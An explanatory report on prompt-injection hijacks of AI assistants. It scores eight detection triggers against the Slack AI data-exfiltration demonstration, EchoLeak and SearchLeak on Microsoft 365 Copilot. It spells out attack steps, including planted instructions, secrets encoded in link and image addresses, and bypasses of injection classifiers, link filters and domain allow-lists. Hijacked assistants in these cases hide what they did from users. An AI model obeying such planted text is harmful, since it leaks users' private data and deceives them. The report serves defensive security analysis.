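# Warning signals in documented hijacks of AI assistants and agents

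## What is a hijacked AI assistant, and what could count as a warning signal?

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer a person's requests, often drawing on that person's email, files and calendar. If it also takes actions, such as sending a message or changing code, it is usually called an agent. A hijack happens when someone other than the user gets an assistant or agent to act for them with the user's access. The attacker seldom needs to log in. They leave instructions where the model will read them, such as in an email or a bug report, and the model follows them.

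*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Defenders therefore need to know whether anything happened in the session, before the damage, that software could have noticed and treated as a reason to stop.

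### How a hijack works inside the user's own session

An agent runs in a loop. Software gives the model text, called its context, that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as a mailbox search. Ordinary software runs the call with the user's permissions and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. Many products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data.

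AI assistants can be hijacked because everything in the context reaches the model in the same form. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an AI system will later read, and the system follows them. In one of the paper's demonstrations, Bing Chat obeyed text on a web page that human visitors could not see. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. A database engine can keep commands and data apart because it handles them differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody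 will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's 1988 description of the problem to coding agents. The deputy "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". For a coding agent, the two masters are the person who installed it and the last document it fetched.

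Login checks don't detect a hijacked agent, because it works inside a session that the real user opened with valid credentials. Checks on the user's device and location pass for the same reason. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) examines the controls of a supercomputing centre one by one. Single sign-on confirms who the user is and file permissions confirm what the account may open, but neither shows whether the user requested an action or the agent picked it up from a poisoned log file. In Li's example, an agent must find out why a computation failed in project A. If text in the log leads it to open project B, to which the user also belongs, the system records a permitted read by a legitimate member. The controls keep no record of the agent's task, so they can't detect that the agent has left it.

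The same gap can occur with ordinary email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a request to summarise invoices can end in a payment. The payment service authenticates the caller correctly but cannot detect that a line in an email triggered the payment.

### The lethal trifecta as a precondition

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the best-known account of when a hijack can steal data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into finding private data and sending it to the attacker. Willison recommends removing one of the three. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests (Willison,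 *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*).

The trifecta covers only data theft, but a hijacked agent can also delete files or run an attacker's code without sending any private data out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two broader terms. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

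The trifecta is a poor warning signal because a mail assistant with web access meets all three conditions as soon as it opens a message from a stranger, which happens every working day whether or not it is under attack. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) measured a closely related difference in the laboratory, between exposure, where injected text is in the context, and commitment, where the model goes on to generate the unsafe action.

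Sinha trained a monitor on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by contrasting runs that turned unsafe with all other runs, as is usual. The monitor separated attacked runs from clean ones perfectly, even when the agent had ignored the attack. But when it compared an attacked run that was about to turn unsafe with an attacked run that stayed safe, it ranked the unsafe one higher only 67% of the time (guessing gives 50%). When trained only on attacked runs, the same kind of monitor reached 76% and a stronger kind reached 85%. The activations therefore contained some sign of the coming unsafe act, but the first monitor had learned to spot attacks and mostly missed it.

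### Eight candidate triggers

A candidate trigger is a condition that software could check during a session and use as a reason to hold an action. An agent offers four places to check:

- The input checkpoint lies where text enters the context.
- The tool-call checkpoint comes after the model has proposed an action and before software runs it.
- Rendering is the moment when an app turns the model's answer into what the screen shows. It matters because an image in an answer can make the app request a web address by itself, and the address can carry data.
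- The network checkpoint is the last, where a request leaves for another machine.

Real products spread their defences over these places. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that researchers demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack had to get past a classifier on incoming email, a filter that stripped links from answers, and a browser rule about which domains could supply images.

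| | Trigger | What software must observe | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detector alert | A classifier's verdict that a text is a likely prompt injection | Input |
| 2 | Untrusted text in context | Who wrote each text the model has read, and whether the user has vouched for them | Input |
| 3 | Task mismatch | The user's request, beside everything the agent then reads or does | Tool call |
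| 4 | New destination | The address, account or domain that data or an action goes to, and those used before | Tool call, rendering, network |
| 5 | Sensitive content going out | Secrets or private data in outgoing messages, links and files | Tool call, rendering, network |
| 6 | Wider audience | Who could read the private original, and who will be able to read the copy | Tool call |
| 7 | Changed component | The present version of a tool, plug-in or package, and the approved one | Tool call |
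| 8 | Unusual action or rate | The account's past actions, with their size and timing | Tool call, network |

A detector has to judge text with little context. OpenAI found that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, such as a planted email that reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting, and that input classifiers do not usually catch them. Slower analysis is possible, but *AgentWatcher* (2026) recommends running its detector only before tool calls on a high-risk list, because it needs around 10 seconds of reasoning. Trigger 1 then fires at the tool call instead of at the input, which loses some of the warning time.

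Detecting the warning signal of untrusted text in an agent's context requires only a reliable record of where the text came from, not a judgement of its content. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes one way to keep such records. Every piece of data is labelled trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. A program outside the model checks the labels against a policy before each tool call, and nothing written in an email can change the labels.

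The same labels can list who may read each piece of data, so a system can check whether a message would reach someone not permitted to read its sources. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent has read an email from Priya with early sales figures and another from Marco, who is curious about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second, so a reply that draws on both may go only to Alex. Sending it to Marco triggers the check, even though the example involves no attacker.

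Task mismatch comes closest to what a hijack is, but it is probably the hardest of the eight to compute, since users phrase requests loosely. *HARDE* (2026) contains a test case where it works. A user asks an agent to upload some files to GitHub, the code-hosting service, and text in a repository file leads the agent to propose inviting an outsider as a collaborator. The agent was allowed to send invitations, so a fixed rule about actions would have allowed this one. The monitor blocked the invitation because it was unrelated to the upload and came from text in the file.

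Triggers 4 and 5 both concern data leaving the agent. A list of known domains is too coarse for trigger 4, because an attacker can have an account on a service that the agent already uses. Willison reports that researchers at Prompt Armor showed this in January 2026 by getting Anthropic's Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to Anthropic's own servers under the attacker's key. For trigger 5, ChatGPT checks for information from the conversation in data it is about to send to a third party. If it finds any, it blocks the transfer or asks the user. OpenAI says its link safeguards cover leaks through the web address itself, but not whether the page at that address is trustworthy.

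Software can easily detect a changed component if it checks more than the component's name. Microsoft (2025) warned that a tool can change after a user has approved it and then act in ways it never declared. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt such a case offline. When approval was based on the tool's name, harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions. When software instead compared a hash (a short fingerprint that changes with any edit) of the tool's description at every call, harm followed in none of 16. This check would not catch a tool that was already malicious when approved.

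Conventional monitoring mainly looks for unusual actions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that this fails against hijacked agents, because they submit jobs and open files much as their users do. David C is more hopeful about one kind of unusual activity, a run of failed tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack by trial and error, and the failed calls may reveal their early attempts.

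### When a trigger counts as in time

Each trigger is a test on the record of a session. Let *t* be the first step at which the trigger fires and *h* the harm point, the step after which nobody can prevent the damage, such as the request that sends data to the attacker. The lead time is *h* − *t*, measured in steps, or in minutes if the record includes clock times. The trigger is *in time* only if *t* < *h* and there is still an action to hold, such as a tool call that has not run. It is *late* if it fires after the harm point or when there is nothing left to hold, and *silent* if it never fires. If the public record has too little information to decide, the verdict is *cannot tell*.

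This rule is more generous than the one for coding agents in *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026). *StepShield* credits an alert only if it comes within three steps after the agent first departs from its task, and counts anything earlier as a false alarm. This is reasonable, because in the paper's tests a set of 847 pattern rules caught 86% of the misbehaving runs, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still doing legitimate work. In a hijack, however, the planted text arrives before the agent departs from its task, and a defender would want an alert at that point. So an early alert can count as in time here, but its value depends on how often the same trigger fires on ordinary work.

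Even if a warning signal appears "in time", the user might not stop the attack. Claude Desktop asks users by default to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. In an Anthropic study that Willison discusses, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it.

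### An invented example

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to summarise the day's unread messages, and a stranger has planted instructions in one of them. Willison, in *33 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a very similar scenario that Google DeepMind built for its own attack tests. The session runs as follows:

1. The assistant reads the unread messages, including the stranger's.
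2. It searches older mail for the user's passport number.
3. It proposes an email to an outside address, with the number in the text.
4. The mail service sends the email.
5. The assistant shows the user a summary that mentions none of this.

The harm point is step 4. Suppose also that no tool has changed since approval, that the mail service checks its logs for unusual activity once an hour, and that the published account of the attack leaves out whether a detector was running.

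| Trigger | First fires | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector alert | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot tell |
| 2. Untrusted text in context | Step 1 | 3 steps | In time |
| 3. Task mismatch | Step 2 | 2 steps | In time |
| 4. New destination | Step 3 | 1 step | In time |
| 5. Sensitive content going out | Step 3 | 1 step | In time |
| 6. Wider audience | Step 3 | 1 step | In time |
| 7. Changed component | Never | None | Silent |
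| 8. Unusual action or rate | After step 5 | None | Late |

Some of these results depend on how the designer builds the check. Trigger 8 was late because the logs were reviewed hourly. The account had never sent mail through the assistant before, so a first-time check at the tool call would have fired at step 3. Trigger 6 fires because the software in this example keeps lists of readers. A cruder version that only distinguishes public places from private ones would not have fired, since an email to one stranger is not a public post.

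The earliest warning is also the weakest. At step 1, the session looks like any other in which a stranger has sent a message. By step 3, the assistant is about to send a passport number to an unknown address. That is far better evidence, but if the assistant runs without approvals, the remaining step may take less than a second.

### Two limits of looking back

An analyst reviewing a published hijack already knows how it ended, and this hindsight affects judgments of task mismatch most. The passport search looks absurd to anyone who has read the stranger's email with suspicion, but software at step 2 would have had to distinguish it from the many odd but harmless searches that assistants make. Analysts can partly guard against hindsight by fixing the definitions before opening the cases and evaluating each trigger using only the information available by step *t*. They may still be tempted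 to read a loose request strictly because they know the outcome.

Published cases are also a selective sample. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue of agent incidents probably over-represents the kind people write about. In prompt injection, those are mostly researchers' demonstrations. Researchers have much more reason to write up an attack that got past a vendor's defences than one that a filter stopped at the first step, so the published cases make detectors look worse than they are. Hijacks that nobody noticed are missing too, and they may be the ones that gave the least warning.

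## Which signals were present when Slack AI could leak private messages?

Slack is a workplace messaging service, and Slack AI answers questions from the messages and files a company keeps there. In August 2024, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company PromptArmor, described how an employee could use Slack AI to steal a secret from a colleague's private channel. This was a researchers' demonstration with no known victims.

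Slack AI uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for text that seems relevant to a question and adds it to the model's context for use in the answer. The search covers the user's private channels and every public channel in the workspace (the company's own area of Slack), including public channels the user has never joined. Anyone with an account can therefore write text that may reach the model when a colleague asks a question.

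The demonstration had five steps:

1. A user stores an API key, which is a password for software, in a private channel with no other members.
2. The attacker creates a public channel, also with no other members, and posts a message containing instructions for the model.
3. The user asks Slack AI for the key, and the search retrieves both messages.
4. Slack AI shows an error message with a link for logging in again. The link leads to the attacker's website, and its address contains the key.
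5. The user clicks the link. The browser requests the address, and the attacker reads the key in the website's log.

The harm occurs when the user clicks the link. Until then, the key has appeared only on its owner's screen, and a user who gets suspicious can close the answer without leaking the key. The user may take several seconds or more to click, which gives a defender far more time than when an agent acts without approval. An app that loads link previews automatically would remove this delay, as PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* later explained.

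### How the eight triggers score

| Trigger | First fires | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector alert | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot tell |
| 2. Untrusted text in context | Step 3 | 2 steps | In time, if colleagues can count as untrusted |
| 3. Task mismatch | Never | None | Silent |
| 4. New destination | Step 4 | 1 step | In time, if software checks links in answers |
| 5. Sensitive content going out | Step 4 | 1 step | In time, if software checks links in answers |
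| 6. Wider audience | Never | None | Silent |
| 7. Changed component | Never | None | Silent |
| 8. Unusual action or rate | Never | None | Silent |

Whether the untrusted-text signal was present depends on how the designer defines "untrusted". The attacker was a colleague, so a rule covering only web pages and outside email would have missed the attack. A rule that flags text from anyone the user hasn't vouched for would have caught it at step 3, because the user had never joined the attacker's channel. But in a large company, that rule would also flag many ordinary searches, which often return messages from people the user has never met. A narrower rule could flag messages from public channels whose only member is the author. PromptArmor points out that companies accumulate so many public channels that nobody would notice one more, but software can easily count a channel's members. An attacker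 who knew the rule could avoid it by posting in a busy channel.

No public record shows whether Slack ran a detector on retrieved messages at the time. If it did, the detector had more than the two steps in the table to check, because the planted message was in the channel before the user asked anything. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 36 attacks and studies and classes its persistence as dependent on retrieval, meaning that the text stays in storage and can work again each time a search finds it. A scan of the user's question would have found nothing, because the question was innocent, but a scan of the planted message when it was posted might have caught it hours or days earlier.

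The task-mismatch signal was absent because the user had asked for the key. Answering required reading the private message, and the attacker's message was a reasonable search result because it named the same key. A stricter check might have noticed that the user asked for a key and got a login link, but office software often asks people to log in again, so calling this prompt a mismatch takes some hindsight.

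The last three triggers had little to detect. Slack AI shows an answer only to the person who asked, so the key did not move to a place where more people could read it. No tool had changed since it was approved, and one question followed by one click is normal use.

### Why the check belongs at rendering

Slack AI wrote an answer containing a link, and the user's browser made the request that carried the key to the attacker. A safeguard that holds an agent's outgoing emails or web requests would not have stopped the leak, because Slack AI itself sent nothing to the attacker. A company's web filter might still have blocked the browser's request, but the request would have looked like nothing more than an employee opening a link. The last good time for a check was when Slack rendered the answer, before the user could click on anything.

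When an answer is rendered, software can compare each link in it with the private text in the model's context. It has to check the links specifically because the key was also the correct answer to the user's question, so a scanner that searched the whole answer for secrets would also flag legitimate answers. A key inside the address of an outside website is much stronger evidence of a leak, since a user who wants to read a key doesn't need to send it anywhere.

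The new-destination check is a little harder to build. The attacker's message already contained the website's domain, so the link would have passed a check that only looked for domains new to the workspace. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by comparing the exact address with an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. If the address is already public, it probably doesn't contain one user's secret. If it isn't in the index, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. An address that a model had just built around a private key would almost certainly fail this test.

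OpenAI decided not to rely on a list of trusted sites. Many reputable sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker may be able to use one to get around the list. Strict lists also cause many false alarms, which people learn to click through.

Other companies check links at the same place. Google's defences for Gemini include removing suspicious web addresses. Such a check must cover every screen that displays the answer. In PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, an app blocked a malicious answer, but a developer's log viewer later displayed it and leaked the data.

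### What the user could have noticed

The most obvious clue was that the answer gave an error message instead of a key the user knew was there. Hovering over the link would also have shown an unfamiliar address containing the key. Both clues came before the harm point, but noticing them depended on the user pausing over a familiar kind of login prompt.

In the demonstration, the answer cited only the user's own private channel and not the attacker's channel, although Slack says answers cite the messages or files that informed them. The planted message was also missing from the first page of search results, so a user who searched for it might have given up before finding it. PromptArmor considers the missing citation a fault in itself, because it makes the attack very hard to trace.

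A missing citation would be a poor warning sign, however, because models often omit citations when nobody is attacking them. *OmniTrace* (2026) asked the open model Qwen2.5-Omni to cite a source after each sentence, and 18% of its answers about documents cited no valid source.

A citation that is present can also mislead. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) tested question-answering systems in which an attacker controlled one source and the correct evidence remained available. The planted source raised the rate of wrong answers from 1% to 68%. On the most susceptible model, 64% of answers were wrong and also cited a trusted source that the attacker had chosen, even though the planted text contained no instructions. Checking whether the cited source supports the answer can expose some false citations, but it can't reveal the planted source because it covers only the cited one. This check would have been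 even less useful in the Slack case, because the cited private message did contain the key.

Software can instead work out which texts shaped an answer. Guo does this by removing one source at a time and measuring how much the model's answer changes. In the Slack demonstration, the answer without the attacker's message would presumably have shown the key instead of the error message. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster method based on the model's attention weights, numbers that indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of its context. On one set of questions, 95% of the texts the method picked out were planted, and it found 95% of the planted texts. It took about 10 seconds per answer, compared with more than 100 for an earlier method.

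Wang, Geng and colleagues designed this tracing for investigations after an attack, and 10 seconds is a long wait for a search result. Tracing also shows only that a text influenced the answer, as every good source does. It would be most useful combined with the check for untrusted text. If the message that most influenced an answer came from a stranger's channel and the answer didn't cite it, that would be a fairly specific reason to hold the answer.

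### The phishing variant

In PromptArmor's second demonstration, the attacker's message named a person, such as the user's manager. When the user asked about that person's messages for the day, Slack AI displayed a login link to the attacker's website. The demonstration stopped there and took no private data from Slack, but a real attacker could put a fake login page at that address. The harm point would then be when the user submits a password, one step after the click.

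Two verdicts change. The trigger for sensitive content going out becomes silent, because the link contains no secret and the user would type the password on a website that Slack does not control. Task mismatch changes from silent to in time, at least for software that compares authors, because the user wanted messages written by the manager and the answer came from a message by someone else. The signal is weak, since a search for a manager's messages can easily return messages about the manager too.

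The new-destination trigger still comes in time, with one more step to spare. But OpenAI's test of exact addresses might miss the link, because a phishing page can have a fixed address that a crawler has already recorded. A check against addresses the user or company has visited before would be more likely to catch it.

This time, the answer cited the attacker's channel. A user who opened the citation would have found the planted message before reaching the harm point. PromptArmor concluded that Slack AI's citations were fairly random, which is another reason not to base an alarm on them.

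### Slack's first reply and its patch

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. After two rounds of questions, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said that the information in PromptArmor's first video had been posted in a public channel, and that every member of a workspace can search public channels, which it called "intended behavior".

Slack was right about its access rules. The user was allowed to read both messages, and the attacker never opened the private channel. But in its reply, Slack missed that text from the public channel could control what Slack AI did with text from the private one. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. The reply also shows how citations can mislead an investigator, since Slack used one as evidence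 that the information was already public.

PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that under very limited circumstances, someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data", but that it had no evidence at that time of unauthorised access to customer data. ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* quotes a spokesperson who added that Slack would notify affected customers if it learned of any. Slack did not explain in either statement what the patch changed.

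### More sources of untrusted text

On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began to use uploaded files in its answers. Slack said it would draw on most file types by default, with exceptions that included images and spreadsheets, and that administrators could restrict this.

This mattered because both demonstrations required an attacker with an account in the workspace. With files, an outsider could hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change, so it never tried this, but it thought the attack was very likely to work. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack's owner, Salesforce, did not answer when asked about the risk.

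Files also make it harder to decide which text is untrusted. A close colleague may upload a PDF that a stranger wrote. Software that labels text by who posted it would mark the file as trusted and give no warning. The range of sources has grown since then, and Slack's *Privacy Principles* now lists emails, transcripts of recorded clips, and linked documents from services such as Google Drive and Box.

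### What Slack has changed since

Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) describes guardrails that Slack now has, including web address filtering to reduce phishing, validation of the model's output, and steps to make prompt injection less likely. If an answer fails the checks, Slack may change or block it. Administrators can turn off the additional content filters, but the other guardrails, including web address filtering, stay on.

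Address filtering is the most relevant change, because it applies to the link that both demonstrations depended on. The content filters would probably have been less useful, because Slack's *AI Principles* describes them as analysing users' queries before they reach the AI, and the query in both demonstrations was harmless. Slack's other steps against prompt injection may cover retrieved messages, but the company gives few details.

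Slack says its assistant, now called Slackbot, can also draft and send email if administrators allow it and users connect their accounts. For outside tools connected through MCP, Slack began with read-only access and says that tools that write or delete data will need the user's confirmation each time. A hijacked Slackbot might therefore try to send data out itself, and software could pause that action when Slackbot calls the tool.

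## Which signals did the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot give off?

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions from their email, files, calendar and chats. Like Slack AI, it searches for relevant text and adds what it finds to a language model's context. The Slack attacker needed an account in the company's workspace, but anyone can send an email to a mailbox that Copilot searches. Researchers have published two attacks in which Copilot's answers carried private data to an outside server. EchoLeak (2025) required only an email, while SearchLeak (2026) required the user to click a link. Both were demonstrations with no known victims.

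### EchoLeak, one checkpoint at a time

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the team spent about three months working out how Copilot works. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month. Aim published its findings on 11 June. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that found no exploitation.

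Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim's own account of the attack, which passes through five steps:

| Step | What happens | Safeguard in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email with planted instructions arrives from outside the company | Injection classifier |
| 2 | The user later asks Copilot a question, and the search retrieves the email along with internal material | None reported |
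| 3 | Copilot writes an answer with an image in it, and the image's web address contains private data | Link removal |
| 4 | The browser displays the answer and automatically requests the image from a Microsoft service | List of allowed domains |
| 5 | The Microsoft service requests the attacker's address, and the data arrives with the request | None reported |

The harm point is step 5, but the user's company loses control at step 4, when the browser sends its request, because the rest happens on Microsoft's servers.

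The "zero-click" attack still required the user to do something. Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Copilot scans email in the background, but in Ravia's more detailed account, Copilot retrieves the email when the user asks a question. The question could be about almost anything, because the researchers wrote one long email that covered many ordinary office topics.

Aim and Microsoft describe the possible damage differently. According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files the search had retrieved. Microsoft later wrote in a summary of the case that "limited data" could leak under certain conditions. Both descriptions can be right, because the context for one answer holds a small part of what an employee can open, but the planted instructions told Copilot to pick the most sensitive item in it.

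### Why three safeguards stayed silent

Microsoft's classifier checks incoming content for planted instructions and is meant to keep them from reaching the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the email's instructions to the employee who received it and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia considers such an email very hard to detect, though not impossible, and adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks to train classifiers on. Business email is also full of instructions to its readers, so a classifier strict enough to catch this message would probably block a lot of normal mail.

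The link filter removes links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user can click them. However, links can be written in several ways in the notation Copilot uses to format its answers, and the filter didn't catch all of them. The researchers had Copilot use one that it missed. Their first version produced a link that the user had to click. They then switched to an image, which a browser requests without a click.

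The list of allowed domains limits which sites the browser can load images from on the Copilot page. It would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but it included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other web addresses on request. The browser contacted the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it required the user to accept an invitation.

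*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The classifier is probabilistic, so a miss is not very surprising. The domain list is deterministic, and its guarantee held in a narrow sense, because the browser never contacted a forbidden domain. But the guarantee covered only the first domain the data reached, and from there the data went on to the attacker.

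Unlike the Slack case, the Copilot case has a public record of a detector that ran and missed the attack, so the verdict on the detector alert is "silent" rather than "cannot tell". This record doesn't show how often the classifier misses attacks, because Aim's researchers had months to find wording that worked. A real attacker could also rehearse on their own Copilot account, and then the failed attempts that David C hopes will expose attackers would never reach the victim's mailbox.

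Some details that circulate about EchoLeak come from a later reconstruction by Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public material and did not run the attack. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions are inferences. For example, they write that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image, which Ravia's account does not mention. They also leave open whether the final request comes from Microsoft's servers or from the victim's own internet address, while Ravia says the Microsoft service makes it. This matters for the network checkpoint because a company can't monitor a request that starts on Microsoft's servers.

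### How the eight triggers score on EchoLeak

| Trigger | First fires | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector alert | Never | None | Silent |
| 2. Untrusted text in context | Step 2 | 3 steps | In time |
| 3. Task mismatch | Step 3 | 2 steps | In time, if software checks the answer before display |
| 4. New destination | Step 3 | 2 steps | In time, if software reads the whole image address |
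| 5. Sensitive content going out | Step 3 | 2 steps | In time, if software checks image addresses |
| 6. Wider audience | Never | None | Silent |
| 7. Changed component | Never | None | Silent |
| 8. Unusual action or rate | Never | None | Silent |

Four triggers could therefore have fired in time, even though every safeguard in Aim's account failed. Their signals existed, but no software used them in a way that could have stopped the leak.

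### The signals that nobody read

The earliest unused signal was the email's origin. A mail system can identify messages from outside, but none of the three safeguards used that fact to limit what the message could influence. At step 2, Copilot's context held a stranger's message next to internal files. Gruss regards this mixing as the basic design flaw, because the agent handles trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". But harmless requests, such as one to prepare for a customer meeting, produce the same mixture.

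Ravia proposes a narrower signal. The email came from outside the company but contained instructions for its reader to collect information that was not in the email. He calls this the core red flag of the attack, and Aim calls it an "LLM scope violation". Ordinary emails from strangers rarely contain requests for the most sensitive item in the reader's other documents, so this signal should produce fewer false alarms than the presence of outside text alone.

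Software that looks for the violation in the email's wording has the same problem as the classifier, since an attacker can always phrase the request differently. It would be more robust to check whether Copilot has added internal data to a web address supplied by an outside email. Labels like those in Microsoft's information-flow control could reveal when this happens. Aim has a commercial interest in detecting scope violations because it offers its own guardrail against them, but the argument for detecting them doesn't depend on Aim's product.

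The other unread signal was the outgoing address, which by step 3 contained both the private data and the name of the attacker's server. This pattern was already familiar. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that people had already demonstrated in a dozen products.

A check for sensitive content could compare the image address with the private text in Copilot's context, but plain matching might miss the data because, as Microsoft notes, attackers can encode what they put into an address. OpenAI's new-destination check, which compares addresses with an index of public ones, would almost certainly have flagged the EchoLeak image without decoding anything. A check on the domain alone would have approved the request, as the browser's rule did.

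Task mismatch is a weaker signal here than in an agent that sends messages or changes files. Copilot's search was a normal response to a normal question, so software that monitored only what Copilot read would have had little to flag. The mismatch appeared when the answer included an image the user had not asked for. Reddy and Gujral describe a version in which the user asks for sensitive information, so the private data belongs in the answer and only its presence in an image address is out of place.

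### The signals that were absent

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks EchoLeak into four parts: an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to company content, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send a request out. Companies want email and Copilot's access to their content every day, and the other two parts come with the product, so triggers based on changes or oddities had almost nothing to detect.

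No tool or plug-in had changed. The account showed no unusual activity, since the attack took one email, one question and one image. Ravia mentions an alternative in which the attacker sends many emails instead of one long one. A rate check might have detected that at step 1. The wider-audience trigger does not fire, as in the Slack case, because Copilot displayed the answer only to the person who had asked. A version that kept lists of permitted readers and applied them to web requests would have fired, but it would duplicate triggers 4 and 5.

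The user had no reliable clue. The planted text told its reader never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source.

Copilot's audit log holds some of the missing signals, but investigators use it after the event. According to Microsoft's current documentation, the log records details about each item Copilot reads, including its sensitivity label and whether the classifier found an injection. For the EchoLeak email, the log would presumably have recorded that the classifier found nothing. An investigator could still use the item's identifier to find the email and see who sent it. The outgoing address would be harder to recover from the log, because audit logs don't store the full text of prompts and answers, according to TechInformed. Investigators have to look for that text in other Microsoft tools.

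### Why a hold must come before the answer appears

Triggers 3, 4 and 5 have a lead time of two steps on EchoLeak, which makes the time to react look longer than it is. An email can sit in a mailbox for days before Copilot retrieves it to answer a question, and Copilot then takes some seconds to write the answer. The browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears on the screen. Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral give measured times, but a browser normally sends such a request within a fraction of a second, and the Microsoft service can pass it on about as fast. Nobody could read the answer, recognise the problem and close the window in that time.

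EchoLeak's image loaded automatically in the browser, so there was no pause before a click, as the Slack user had, and no natural moment to ask for permission. Microsoft says it relies on the user's explicit consent where it can't sufficiently detect or reduce a threat, as when Copilot drafts an email and the user decides whether to send it.

That leaves three places for a useful hold. Software can examine the email on arrival, keep outside text away from internal data at retrieval, or check the finished answer before the browser receives it. The most time is available on arrival, where even a slow detector would be acceptable because nobody notices a 10-second delay in an email. The best evidence is in the finished answer, which contains both the private data and the destination, but checking it has to be quick and delays the first words on the screen.

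Reddy and Gujral suggest defences at all three places, including using only internal sources by default and checking every answer against policy. Their table of which defences would stop which step is theoretical, since they ran no experiments.

### SearchLeak, where the filter acted too late

A year later, the security company Varonis found another way to make Copilot leak data. Its report, *SearchLeak* (2026), describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through a user's email, meetings and files. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), says that attackers had not exploited the flaw and that Microsoft had fully mitigated it. Varonis published its report on 15 June.

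The attack ran as follows:

1. The user clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot's search page opens and takes its prompt from text in the link.
2. Copilot follows the prompt and searches the user's mailbox.
3. Copilot starts to write an answer with an image in it. The image's address contains the title of an email, which might include a login code.
4. While Copilot is still writing, the browser requests the image from Bing, Microsoft's search engine.
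5. Bing requests the attacker's address to fetch the supposed image, and the title arrives with the request.
6. Copilot finishes its answer, and a safety filter turns the image into harmless text.

The harm point is again step 5. Unlike the EchoLeak safeguards, which gave no signal, the filter at step 6 detected the dangerous part of the answer and neutralised it, as Microsoft had intended, but the data had already gone.

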